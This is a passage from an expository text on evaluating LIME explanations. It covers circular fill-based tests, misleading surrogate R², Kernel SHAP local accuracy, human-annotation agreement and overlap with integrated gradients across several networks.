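But these tests use the same kind of damaged input as the explanation. If a network reacts to black patches because they look like a crossword puzzle, both the explanation and the test will reflect that reaction. An explanation can then score well by predicting the effect of black patches, even though the original photograph had none.

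The fill used in a test can also decide which explanation does best. In the earlier linear example, the bright region had the larger effect with a black fill, and the dark region had the larger effect with a white fill. A test on this example would therefore favour the explanation made with the same fill.

Using several fills, including some that the explanation did not use, makes the test less circular. Comparing LIME with a baseline that ignores the classifier also helps. For example, a program that always chooses the middle of the image may do well on photographs with a central object. LIME should score higher than this baseline before anyone concludes that LIME identified what the classifier used.

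### Fidelity

The surrogate's R² can be high even when an explanation is misleading. Suppose a network's output for a photograph is 0.9 and falls by 0.01 for every black patch, whatever the patch covers. When LIME replaces regions with black, its surrogate fits these outputs perfectly, so R² is 1 and every region gets a coefficient of 0.01. These coefficients show how the network reacts to black patches, but not which parts of the photograph led to the prediction.

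Conversely, R² can be low even when the explanation identifies the right regions. The earlier detector outputs 1 only when three regions are all present. With a wide kernel, image LIME assigns importance only to those three regions, but the surrogate's R² is 0.43 because a linear model cannot reproduce the detector's sudden switch from 0 to 1. For a detector that needs five regions, R² falls to 0.16.

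Patel's study of age groups shows that R² can also stay nearly the same when the explanation changes. The median R² was between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including the one where LIME's score for age changed by 3.2 times its normal variation between runs. When he turned on LIME's default setting, which divides numbers into bins, the median rose to about 0.62. This was a better fit, but the surrogate was then describing bins instead of the original numbers.

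Checking Kernel SHAP's local accuracy is even less informative, because the method forces the scores to add up to the required total for every classifier. In Patel's experiment, the scores missed that total by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which shows only that the calculation worked.

### Human annotations and recent models

An explanation's agreement with human annotators does not show that it identifies what the classifier relied on, and the annotators also disagree with one another. In the three datasets that Mihaila and colleagues used to test LIME-LLM, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

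Their results for ordinary LIME also show that a repeatable average score doesn't mean the explanations are correct. Over 30 seeds, LIME scored below chance on the grammar task, with a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.002. If it was explaining the opposite class, it did so very consistently across seeds.

The narrow interval does not mean that each text's explanation was repeatable either, because errors on individual texts partly cancel in an average, as they did in the image experiments with different seeds. The interval on the sentiment task was ±0.003. If this is the uncertainty of the mean over 30 seeds and the errors on the 50 texts are independent, the score for one text typically varied by about 0.06 between seeds.

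Like the recent repeatability tests, the correctness tests from 2026 mainly use older classifiers such as BERT, ResNet-50 and Inception V3. They don't show how often LIME identifies the features that a current large language model or image model relies on.

### Agreement with integrated gradients

Another way to check LIME is to compare it with a method that works differently. Garreau and Mardaoui compared it with integrated gradients on five networks besides the two mentioned earlier. They used 1,000 small colour pictures from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs from an ImageNet competition. They measured the overlap between the two methods' explanations using the Jaccard coefficient.

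| Network | Images | Layers | Top-five overlap | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet type | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet type | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
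| Inception V3 | ImageNet type | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the two lists share about 2.6 of their top five superpixels. The chance level of 0.05 given earlier assumes 60 superpixels. It would be about 0.21 with 15 superpixels, so 0.05 may be too low a baseline for the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The near-perfect result comes from a network that classified only 35% of its test images correctly.

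The overlap falls as the networks become deeper, which fits the theory. LIME and integrated gradients give identical scores in the limit for a linear classifier, but they measure different things for a nonlinear one. Integrated gradients changes all the regions gradually and together, while LIME removes whole regions in random combinations.

Suppose a classifier adds 0.7 for a face and 0.2 for a collar. The face covers three regions, and its contribution is 0.7 times the product of their visibilities, each from 0 to 1. Image LIME with a wide kernel gives each face region 0.7/4 = 0.175, so the collar ranks first with 0.2. Integrated gradients gives each face region 0.7/3 ≈ 0.233, so the face regions rank first. Neither method has made a mistake, and both values differ from the 0.7 drop in output caused by removing any one face region from the full image.

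Methods can therefore disagree because they measure different things, but also because of an error or because one method does not suit the classifier. Sampling error in LIME lowers the overlap, and running LIME several times on each image would show by how much. With a random forest, disagreement counts against integrated gradients, because the forest's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients then gives every region a score of zero, even when removing one changes the prediction.

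Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that they are correct either, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not test which was more correct. Both methods depend on the difference between the original image and its replacement. Replacing a region with its mean colour leaves a flat region unchanged, so both methods give it a score of zero, even if the classifier depends entirely on its colour.
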